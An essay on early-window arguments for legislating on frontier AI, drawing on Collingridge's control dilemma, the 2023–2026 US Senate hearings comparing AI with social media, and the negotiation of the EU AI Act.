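# Early-Window Arguments for Frontier AI Legislation

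## The control dilemma and the argument for legislating early

Early-window arguments hold that a legislature should pass a law on a new technology soon, because the period in which a law can shape that technology without great difficulty will end. Since 2021, lawmakers in the European Union, the US Congress, California and New York have made this argument for rules on advanced AI, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Opponents reply that nobody can yet write a good law for a technology that changes so quickly, and that a bad law would be hard to repeal. Both positions echo a 1980 book on why societies find technology difficult to control.

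### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet predict its effects on society. By the time they discover the bad effects, the technology has become part of the economy and of daily habits, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Nordmann, *A forensics of wishing*, 2010). Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which people gain information about a technology as they lose the power to change it.

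Collingridge's evidence came mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. According to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge drew on nuclear power, the main sources of air and water pollution, and the longer history of the car. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his electricity case, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they err on the high side when they forecast demand. Utilities then build large central power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast come true. At the next round of planning, large stations again look safe while energy efficiency and small local plants look risky, so the circle can continue without anyone being foolish or dishonest.

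Social scientists use a broader term, path dependence, for the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones by making change harder. The car is the standard example. ACOLA's *locked into the car* (2018), from Australia's learned academies, traces how mass production, interchangeable parts and marketing set petrol cars apart from their electric and steam rivals. Social norms and land use then adapted to the car, and the industry adapted to them. Path dependence also applies to laws, which complicates the early-window argument.

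### The remedy that citations leave out

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to resolve the dilemma. Forecasting needs unbiased experts, and he doubted that such people exist, as Asveld (2016) notes in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*. He started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people will always make mistakes, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom's case for proceeding in small steps. If decision-makers are bound to be wrong sometimes, they should prefer decisions they can easily correct.

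Genus and Stirling recover several tests from the book that give this advice some precision:

- *Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Lower is better.
- Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, options with low *fixed costs* are preferable, since a mistake then wastes less money.
- A decision is *insensitive to error* when people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and when having made it costs little compared with having chosen correctly.
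- *Keeping options open* means maintaining several technical routes, so that no single one becomes indispensable.

If demand stalls, a utility that builds ten small plants one after another can stop at the third, but one that has ordered a single enormous plant has to finish it or write it off. Nuclear power did badly on these tests because of its long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

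Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of the book. Recent writing on AI partly supports this complaint. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, concludes directly from the dilemma that governance should be built now, although it also calls for flexible institutions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) is closer to the book and notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome through governance that adapts to new evidence.

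The control dilemma alone does not support early regulation. Half of it counts against regulating early, since Collingridge wrote that people at that stage know too little about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". His remedy does not settle when to legislate either. Passing a statute and leaving the technology alone are both decisions made in partial ignorance, and either may be hard to reverse. His tests compare how hard each would be to correct.

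Collingridge wrote mainly about choosing between technologies, so applying his tests to statutes extends his work. His remedy of learning from mistakes also assumes that society survives them in good enough shape to learn. Genus and Stirling concede that the small steps he recommends fit poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand fast, large-scale action. Anyone who expects sudden, irreversible harm from AI will have the same reservation.

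### Four premises and a conclusion

Politicians rarely spell out the early-window argument in full. Written out, it runs:

1. Controlling the technology costs less now than it will later.
2. The window for cheap control is closing.
3. Legislators already know enough to do something useful.
4. If an early law proves wrong, legislators can correct it.

Therefore, legislatures should act now.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers a general reason to accept the claim about cost. A failure in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure can spread into other systems, so the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early precautions, such as extra guardrails after a worrying test, tend only to add up. This argument depends on how tightly AI systems connect to one another and to everything else, and the paper gives no measurements of either kind of cost. Parson's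 history of environmental regulation provides a counterexample. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they did eventually bring the pollution under control. Campaigners often lost the first round or two and won later, because growing traffic made the harm undeniable while engineers made the remedies cheaper. However, Parson counts this pattern as a success only where the environment can recover and nothing collapses in the meantime.

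The claim that the window is closing conflates two windows. One is technical. Current frontier rules rely on computing power as a bottleneck, because only a few developers can afford the enormous calculations of pretraining, the first and traditionally the most expensive stage of building a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that if new capabilities come from elsewhere, regulators would have to find another bottleneck, demand more transparency or greatly expand their own capacity. The other is a policy window, a limited period in which a law is politically and practically possible, which a scandal may open or a change of government may shut. The two windows need not move together. The same paper predicts that calls for regulation will mount as risks grow and the gaps in current rules become clear, so a law could become easier to pass even as the technical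 problem got harder.

How much legislators need to know about a technology before regulating it depends on what they want to do. A duty to report serious accidents takes far less foresight than a ban on a particular design. Parson argues that a new technology does not always bring a new kind of risk. A novel engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists already understand. But he also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including one that involves "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". That is a fair description of a general-purpose AI model, the EU's term for a model that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that some early attempts to regulate activity in cyberspace over-extended.

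The EU's experience with biofuels gives some reason to doubt that early laws are easy to correct. As Asveld recounts, the EU promoted biofuels as a green alternative to petrol and diesel. A 2003 directive required suppliers to blend them into ordinary fuel, and a later one obliged member states to draw 10 per cent of transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. Evidence then accumulated that growing crops for fuel pushes food farming onto newly cleared land, which releases carbon. The European Commission proposed to cap the contribution of crop-based biofuels at 5 per cent. After member states and producers resisted, it raised the proposed cap to 7 per cent and left the land-clearing effect out of its carbon accounts. An industry representative argued that stricter rules would be unfair to firms that had already invested. Those firms had invested because of the law, and in Asveld's account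 biofuels would never have grown so far without it. The parallel with AI is loose, since this law subsidised and required a technology, whereas a safety law restricts one.

Genetic engineering offers a closer parallel. EU law sorted its products into "contained use" and "deliberate release". *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* finds that this division suited the few applications that existed when legislators drew it up but no longer fits what biologists build. Regulators stretched the categories to fit some products, such as those in textile dye houses, at considerable expense, but the categories caused problems for an arsenic biosensor.

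These cases show a tension in the argument for legislating early. Technologies become difficult to change because people invest in them, organise around them and defend them, and people do the same with laws. Anyone who argues that AI will soon be too entrenched to regulate, but that a mistaken AI law will be easy to amend, needs to explain why the law would not become entrenched too.

Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Those who would wait for evidence mainly deny that legislators know enough, and many also doubt that anyone would repair a mistaken law. Sceptics of the comparison with social media question whether acting earlier would have cost less or worked better in that case, which undercuts the claim that waiting raises the cost of regulation. Others see no closing window, because public concern about AI may make laws easier to pass over time. Critics worried about competition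 doubt that mistaken rules would be corrected. Jelinek, in *The EU AI Act proposal*, warned during negotiations over the law that large technology companies could afford compliance costs that smaller firms could not, and companies that have already paid those costs have a reason to keep rules that burden their rivals. Supporters of the federal moratorium on state AI laws asked for more time and also disputed which legislature should act at all. Their proposal was a form of learning period moratorium, a time-limited ban on new AI-specific rules to let evidence accumulate first.

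### Five questions about flexibility

A good deal hangs on correction, because a law that legislators can cheaply repair excuses a good deal of ignorance at the start. The flexibility of a law means how quickly, how cheaply, by whom and in which directions it can change after it passes. Five questions turn that into something checkable:

1. **Who can change the law?** Sometimes only the full legislature can. An agency may have the power to update parts of it. In the EU the Commission can sometimes do so through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a new full legislative procedure.
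2. **How fast can they do it?** An amendment that takes four years offers little help with a technology that changes in months.
3. **In which direction?** A law may be easy to loosen and hard to tighten, or the reverse. Biofuels policy proved hard to tighten.
4. **Can it reach risks that its drafters did not foresee?** The EU's two categories for genetic engineering largely failed here.
5. **Does it produce the information needed to revise it?** Reports, audits and incident records shorten the time between a mistake and its discovery.

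The last question draws most on Collingridge. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, places him among the thinkers who would introduce a technology gradually, watch its effects and adjust. A law that produces no observations provides no basis for those adjustments.

The text of a statute will not answer all five. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports a poll of 29 European experts, held over two rounds in mid-2024. The panel broadly agreed that whether AI law stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. Only two of the 22 respondents in the first round and one of the 19 in the second came from industry, so this is mainly the view of officials, academics and campaigners. It is still plausible, because a regulator with the power to update a rule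 also needs the staff to do it.

### Terms and dates

Three more terms recur in the debates. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Developers can estimate this figure before release, but it measures danger only indirectly. Preemption is when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's, as when Congress displaces state laws. Legislative findings are the opening clauses of a US statute, in which the legislature states its official reasons for the law. These may differ from the reasons legislators voted for it.

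The main events, in order:

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **May 2023:** US senators question Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and compare AI with social media.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models.
- **June 2025:** A working group that Newsom convened publishes its report on frontier AI policy.
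- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- **November 2025:** The European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen or delay parts of EU digital law, including the AI Act.
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, her state's frontier AI law.
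- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

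## The argument from social media in the US Congress

American lawmakers usually make the early-window argument by pointing to social media. They say Congress left the platforms largely alone while they grew and should not do the same with AI, though historians of the internet may dispute that account. As early as March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Aleksander Mądry, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House committee that he hoped the country would not reuse "the same playbook we used for social media", according to Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*. Over the next six months, three hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee made the comparison with social media the standard reason for acting.

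### The hearings of 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May, with a recording that warned about technology outpacing regulation. ChatGPT had written the words, and software had cloned his voice to speak them. He then said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and must now meet it on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

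Others at the hearing agreed. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, compared AI with the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and called the failure to regulate social media "very destructive". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that Congress "cannot afford to be as late" with generative AI, because its effects would exceed those of social media by orders of magnitude. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, came closest of the witnesses to Collingridge's argument. He said that society had acted too slowly on social media and that "many unfortunate decisions got locked in".

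Hawley made the comparison later. In May he asked whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said that the answer was partly up to Congress. Courthouse News reported him as saying that month that the window for action was closing rapidly, but the transcript contains no such remark. By the July hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he was citing social media directly. He said that the companies building AI were "all the same players", and that in his time in the Senate he had seen "absolutely zero movement" towards a floor vote on serious legislation about them. On 12 September, in the committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world".

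Blumenthal's version of the argument became more explicitly about timing. In July he said the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the dangers", and that AI's problems were growing harder to solve each day. In September he warned that "if we let this horse get out of the barn", it would be harder to contain than social media had been. His main evidence of urgency was that several of the July witnesses expected severe biological dangers within about two years. This forecast of when harm might arrive does not show that a law passed in the third year would cost more or work less well than one passed in the first, although people who think the harm would be catastrophic may not need that evidence.

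Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was worried about a different window, the policy window, because the agreement between the two parties might not last long. "If we don't act soon, we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction," she said in July.

### What the mistake was

"We must not repeat the mistake" leaves open what the mistake was. The senators described at least four:

- Congress acted too late. This was the complaint that Coons and Marcus made.
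- Congress trusted companies to regulate themselves. Hawley's word "outsourced" belongs here, as does Blumenthal's objection in July that the safety commitments seven AI companies had just made at the White House were "unspecific and unenforceable".
- Congress gave the companies a liability shield. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who complains three times to a company about bullying on its app, gets no reply, and cannot sue after her child's suicide.
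- Congress had no expert agency to rely on. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress could not possibly keep up with the speed of technology.

Only the complaint about lateness concerns timing. A liability shield that leaves injured people without a remedy is a bad idea in any year, and Congress can remove one, or create an agency, whenever it has the votes. Delay matters to the other complaints only if the companies use the time to become strong enough to block the change. Section 230 fits the timing complaint badly because it was an early law that proved hard to undo. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, recalled the thinking behind it as "give them some breathing space and see what happens". Blumenthal said he had called for abolishing the law some 15 years earlier, when people thought this completely unrealistic.

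Campaigners mixed the complaints too. Writing a week after the May hearing, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) warned in *To Move Forward with AI* of a "narrow window" before generative AI became too entangled with society, the economy and politics for anyone to hold it accountable. This is the early-window argument in nearly pure form. But the lessons they drew from social media were that lawmakers should regulate product design, force companies to disclose more, and change the business model. Those recommendations, if sound, would apply to an old technology as well as a new one.

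### The remedies

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for a bill, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five pillars: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

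Most of the complaints about social media have a counterpart in this list. Distrust of self-regulation led to licensing. A company developing high-risk AI would need government permission, and would have to disclose the limits of its models and give researchers access to data. The complaint about the liability shield led to two provisions that Crowell's *Oversight of AI*, a law firm's account of the September hearing, highlights. One states that Section 230 does not cover AI, and the other creates a private right of action, which lets people who suffer harm sue for themselves. The two senators had introduced a separate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, earlier that summer. The complaint about a lack of expertise led to the oversight body.

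The complaint about lateness gave the framework a timetable but none of its provisions, which came from the other complaints. Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation ready by the end of 2023, and told the September hearing that there would certainly be regulation and the only question was "how soon and what".

The oversight body was also a compromise, as the framework included both an agency and lawsuits. In May, Hawley had doubted that an agency would help, since agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance where a foreign actor spreads false information in bulk. Graham wanted an agency that could issue a licence and take it away. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement,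 thought an agency without money and scientific expertise would be useless because the companies would "run circles around" it.

"We should learn from our failure to regulate social media," Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, told the news site Axios in September 2023. He concluded that the country needed a new independent agency for the major digital platforms, with AI in its remit, and offered the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Communications Commission as models. The agency would develop rules case by case, as courts do, which he called a "common-law regulatory approach". Welch, who had introduced the proposal in the House in 2022, compared the agency with the commissions that Congress had created when railroads overrode farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules.

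Bennet's proposal came closest of any in 2023 to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because an agency with power to make rules can revise them without a new statute. At the May hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave an example of a rule that would need such revision. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, but the number would have to change, and would fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred a test based on what a model can do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. The drawback of Bennet's approach is that a vote to create the agency would decide little about what AI companies must do. Bennet also acknowledged some trepidation among Republicans about adding an agency, according to Axios.

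### Who could agree, and to what

The comparison appealed to both parties partly because it placed the blame on Congress as an institution and a handful of very large companies, rather than on either party. Senators could also connect it to their existing grievances. Booker was concerned about the concentration of corporate power, Durbin about child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales, and Hawley about mental harm to children and interference in elections. The two parties were also already working together. Durbin said that a week before the May hearing, the Judiciary Committee had unanimously passed four bills on the abuse of children online, a subject that had gone almost two decades without attention.

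John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, did not dispute that Congress had failed on social media, but he doubted a premise of the early-window argument, that legislators already knew enough about AI to do better. He told the September hearing that most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first", and that they were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed. He preferred small steps, such as his bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, to tell consumers when a machine had generated what they were seeing and who owned the machine.

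The companies could easily endorse the lesson from social media because it did not commit them to any particular rule. When Durbin said he was unhappy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." Altman went on to support a licensing agency, but he also told Klobuchar that AI "is not social media" and needed a different response. Christina Montgomery of IBM said that AI could not be another era of moving fast and breaking things, but she opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal remarked that industries come before Congress in favour of rules, "but not those rules".

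At the September hearing, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, urged the senators to learn from social media and backed both licences and an independent agency. Hawley then asked him to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was 13. Although Smith had supported licensing for the whole industry, he would not commit to changing the age limit for his own company's product. He said AI was "fundamentally different" from social media because Microsoft had the capacity and the will to fix problems in hours and days. Hawley took this to mean that Microsoft would learn from children's mistakes, and said that social media companies had run the same experiment.

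William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, offered the senators less support than the other executives did. He said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and that no nation or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. If he was right, the window for the United States to control AI alone had already closed. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this view, since its chips were the first place anyone would look for a chokepoint.

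### After 2023

The promised legislation had not appeared by the end of 2023. In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from former employees of AI companies and a former member of OpenAI's board, and Blumenthal was still inviting comments on what he called a draft framework. His metaphor had changed, however. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the session, he fears that "we're already beginning to see the horse out of the barn", and that Congress would repeat the mistake of "too little too late". A few minutes later he says there is no time to lose in making sure the horses are still inside. He never said how anyone would tell when it was too late, so he could keep calling for urgency however long Congress delayed.

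The lesson he stressed most that day was "don't trust big tech", and the witnesses supported it with evidence from AI development itself. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and he supported the framework's oversight body. This is one former employee's account of one company, but it bears directly on whether AI developers can regulate themselves and doesn't depend on the comparison with social media.

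Helen Toner, the former board member, answered the companies' claim that the science was too immature for regulation. She agreed that it was immature but saw this as a reason to act, because developers were putting billions of dollars into systems they could not reliably measure or control, under pressure to move faster than their competitors. She proposed modest measures that suited a legislature that knew little: transparency requirements, research on measurement and safety, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability. Several of these would produce information that Congress could use to correct a law later.

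No federal statute on frontier models followed, and the bills introduced in late 2026 had not become law by early December. The comparison to social media nevertheless remained part of the debate. In 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington used it to argue against the proposal to preempt state AI laws.

Blumenthal and Hawley got further with a narrower bill. In 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved their GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to tell all users that their chatbots are not human and have no professional credentials. According to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, the bill would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide or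 violence. Blumenthal traced the bill to work he and Hawley began in 2023. He told the committee, "I'm done with 'trust us'," and again invoked social media, this time to argue that companies cannot regulate themselves.

The bill had little to do with acting early. In May 2023 Blumenthal had wanted Congress to act before the risks became real. By the time of the vote, parents had told senators what chatbots had done to their children, and Blumenthal credited that hearing with helping to produce the bill. The bill also sets rules for a product and the ages of its users, but not for the development of frontier models. Although the committee backed it unanimously, he warned his colleagues that it was "not across the finish line" and that the companies would send lawyers and lobbyists to stop it.

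## The case for comprehensive law before harm: the EU AI Act

The European Union passed the kind of general AI law that the US Congress had only discussed. The AI Act applies across all sectors and regulates AI mainly by how people use it. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" ones in fields such as hiring, education and policing. For some others, such as deepfakes, it requires only disclosure. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the law with Brando Benifei, told the Washington think tank CSIS in the second half of 2022 that he estimated 80 to 90 per cent of AI would escape regulation (*The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*).

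The Act took more than four years to go from promise to political deal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amended it separately and settled their differences in closed negotiations called trilogues. Politicians explained during this process why the EU should act when it did, but fewer of their reasons than one might expect were about a closing window.

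### A hundred days

In *A Union that strives for more*, her programme as a candidate for president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2019) promised to put forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI in her first 100 days. She set the same deadline for a European Green Deal, a legal instrument on minimum wages and measures on pay transparency. She wrote that AI was changing the world at unprecedented speed, and that many countries had followed the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But her worry about being too late was about industry rather than control, since she feared Europe could no longer build equivalents of the giant cloud-computing companies.

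EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, doubted that the Commission could meet the deadline. Margrethe Vestager, the incoming commissioner for digital policy, repeated the promise at her confirmation hearing but spoke of ethical rules and said she would take care not to over-regulate, according to Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI*. In February 2020, within the 100 days, the Commission published only a consultation paper, and the bill followed 14 months later.

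Gloria González Fuster, a law professor in Brussels, suggests in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulate fast, figure out the details later* (2025) that the race to regulate AI may have existed only on policymakers' agendas. Even so, a self-imposed deadline can open a policy window. Once von der Leyen had promised to legislate, her Commission would have had to explain a failure to do so.

### What waiting would cost

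The European Commission's consultation paper, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was cautious about regulating ahead of the evidence. It said that AI was changing so fast that any framework had to leave room for further developments, and that changes should be limited to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". It gave two main reasons for acting. Clear rules would help people trust AI and so adopt it sooner, and member states had begun to take separate approaches. A German commission had called for five risk-based levels of regulation, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme.

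By April 2021 the European Commission had become somewhat more willing to legislate for problems that had not yet arisen. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the bill, it said the law would intervene where there was already cause for concern or where legislators could reasonably expect it "in the near future". It called the bill "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices" because the bill relied on broad principles and a single definition of AI, and included mechanisms for adapting the rules as the technology changed.

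The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes what officials expected without a law. To reassure customers, companies would go on publishing ethical principles that nobody could enforce. Untrustworthy products would then reach the market, and the public might turn against AI as a whole. Better technical tools for transparency and fairness might help, though unevenly. Meanwhile AI would spread into more sectors, so the same problems would affect more of people's lives. After enough incidents, consumers might come to prefer companies with good records. But there would be "damage done in the meantime", and this preference would favour large firms with well-known brands over small ones. To show how quickly AI was spreading, the Commission cited a 2019 survey in which 42 per cent of European businesses already used at least one AI technology and another 18 per cent planned to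 within two years.

On the Commission's account, each year without a law means more people harmed. This differs somewhat from Collingridge's argument against delay, because it gives no reason to think that a law passed in 2026 would be harder to write or enforce than one passed in 2021.

The worry about national laws is closer to an early-window argument. If several governments had written their own AI rules and companies had adjusted to them, a single European law would have had to replace all of those rules. The Commission warned that developers might move to whichever country regulated least and serve the whole EU from there, and that other countries would respond by limiting access to their markets. But the Commission also had a legal reason to stress this danger. It based the bill mainly on Article 114 of the EU's governing treaty, which allows laws that remove or prevent barriers within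 the single market, so it had to argue that national laws would fragment the market, whatever its other motives were.

### A law about uses

Regulating AI by its uses made sense when most AI systems had only one use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that older machine-learning methods required a new labelled dataset and a new model for each task. A model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre could do markedly worse on similar scans from another. Because each model did a single job, regulating that job in effect regulated the model. The Commission noted in its 2021 impact assessment that most AI systems were simpler still and followed rules written by programmers.

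Tudorache said in his 2022 interview that someone who only produced general code, which others would train and put to a purpose, was "regulation free". Responsibility would fall on whoever turned the code into a product with a risky purpose. An adviser to the EU on the Act recalled in Fortune (2024) that most of the discussions had been about narrow, predictive systems, such as those that help with medical diagnosis or judge whether a borrower is creditworthy.

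OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The model behind it had no particular purpose, so it fitted badly into a law organised by purpose. Under the Act's original design, a small company that used such a model to build a tool for screening job applicants would have carried the duties for a high-risk system, including duties about training data it had never seen. The model's developer could have had few duties or none. CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, criticised this division of duties, saying the Act risked missing the technology giants and burdening smaller European firms that knew little about the AI they relied on.

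Lawmakers had some warning. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in 2020. The member states had mostly negotiated their common position of December 2022 before ChatGPT appeared, and it already contained provisions on general-purpose systems, though it left the detailed duties for later. The CEPS commentator had also helped propose voluntary codes for such systems. ChatGPT's release made this specialist problem one of the most contentious parts of the bill.

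Parliament reopened its text, and according to Gstrein and colleagues, its June 2023 version was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. Developers of what Parliament called foundation models would have to identify risks, test for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and document their work, regardless of the final product. The process was quick by EU standards but slow compared with the industry. Barichella (2023), in *Regulating artificial intelligence at the EU level*, points out that the bill took from April 2021 to June 2023 to win Parliament's approval, while OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT.

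### What the negotiators said about being late

American senators justified their urgency by pointing to social media. When a reporter raised the comparison with Tudorache in September 2023, he agreed that Europe had "in a way, made the same mistake" (Axios, *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington*, 2023). But the mistake he described was mostly one of method. He said the EU had passed the GDPR "quite early on" but relied on a voluntary code of conduct on misinformation for the rest of social media, and took six or seven years to learn that voluntary compliance alone achieves nothing.

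In the US Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal made much the same complaint about self-regulation. The complaint bears on timing because a voluntary code that fails uses up years in which a binding law might have worked. When the reporter also mentioned the view of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that the EU had moved too fast, Tudorache replied that it had moved "just in time".

He had spoken differently in the CSIS interview a year earlier. When the host asked what the GDPR had taught him, he said that national authorities had enforced it inconsistently. He said of European lawmaking in general, "We rush with legislation, some say it's good, some say it's bad."

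Benifei gave other reasons. When Vanham (2023), a journalist at *Fortune*, asked him in July 2023 whether he shared Sam Altman's fear that AI could cause human extinction, Benifei said that reality was "about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". He was defending the law as a response to existing harms, which is hard to reconcile with reading the Act as a law passed before harm. Benifei (2025), in *La costruzione dell’AI Act*, traces the idea of binding rules to a wish to reaffirm a European model of government based on fundamental rights, legal certainty and democratic transparency. That wish would be a reason to regulate AI at any time.

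The evidence that a lesson from social media drove the Act's negotiators is thin, resting largely on one interview in which the journalist supplied the comparison. Others in Brussels said more directly that regulation of online platforms had come too late. A week after the final deal, Georg Riekeles, a policy analyst who did not negotiate the Act, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the EU's two main laws on online platforms were formidable but "10 years late", according to the record at openparliament.ca.

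### The case against fixing the rules in 2023

The most powerful opposition to Parliament's text came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they circulated a joint paper that asked the EU to keep regulating the uses of AI and to rely on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied the technology, and they objected to writing untested norms into law. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

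Their commercial interest does not make the objection wrong. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and regulators had no experience of supervising models like it. Researchers had not agreed on tests for identifying dangerous models. As CEPS pointed out, the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not examined any of the new provisions. Negotiators were now drafting them in trilogues, where outside experts and the public had little chance to contribute. If legislators misjudged where the technology was heading, companies might be bound by the resulting rules for years.

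CEPS, which admired the Act overall, suggested how legislators could postpone some rules and still act. They could pass the law on uses and let a new AI Office write the rules on how model developers must cooperate with the companies that build on their models. They could also add "sunrise clauses" warning the industry that new regulation might follow if problems such as copyright infringement and market concentration persisted. The commentary also blamed the reopening of the bill for the loss of the EU's lead. While Parliament rewrote the bill, China regulated generative AI and the US government obtained voluntary commitments from the largest companies.

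In the Axios interview, Tudorache had already called the White House's voluntary commitments a good start, but said they could only fill a gap for a while because they depended on companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass". By Collingridge's tests, each side had a point. A code of conduct is easy to revise, which suits a technology that nobody understands well. But companies can easily ignore it, and they may be strong enough to resist a law by the time governments admit that the code has failed.

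The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. The deal kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with lighter duties for most and heavier ones for those above the compute threshold. It also took from the opposing side the idea of codes of practice, which would spell out how developers could comply. The final text dropped the term "foundation model" and defined general-purpose AI models by their "significant generality". Gstrein and colleagues suspect that the flexibility of such a general definition was the deciding factor. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

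González Fuster criticizes this looseness, arguing in PubAffairs Bruxelles that the EU rushed into hard law and then put off clarifying basic matters, including what counts as an AI system. Her objection also applies to the CEPS proposal, which would have deferred even more. Rules that officials can fill in later are easier to correct, but until officials fill them in, companies and citizens cannot be sure what the law requires.

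### Who saw a dilemma

The Commission's explanations contain something like both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. When it asked in 2020 for a framework with room to adapt, it conceded that nobody could foresee how AI would develop. It also forecast that problems would spread through society, which implied that delay would do harm. But it justified its timing by citing trust, adoption and fragmentation, and the clearest readings of the Act through the dilemma come from scholars.

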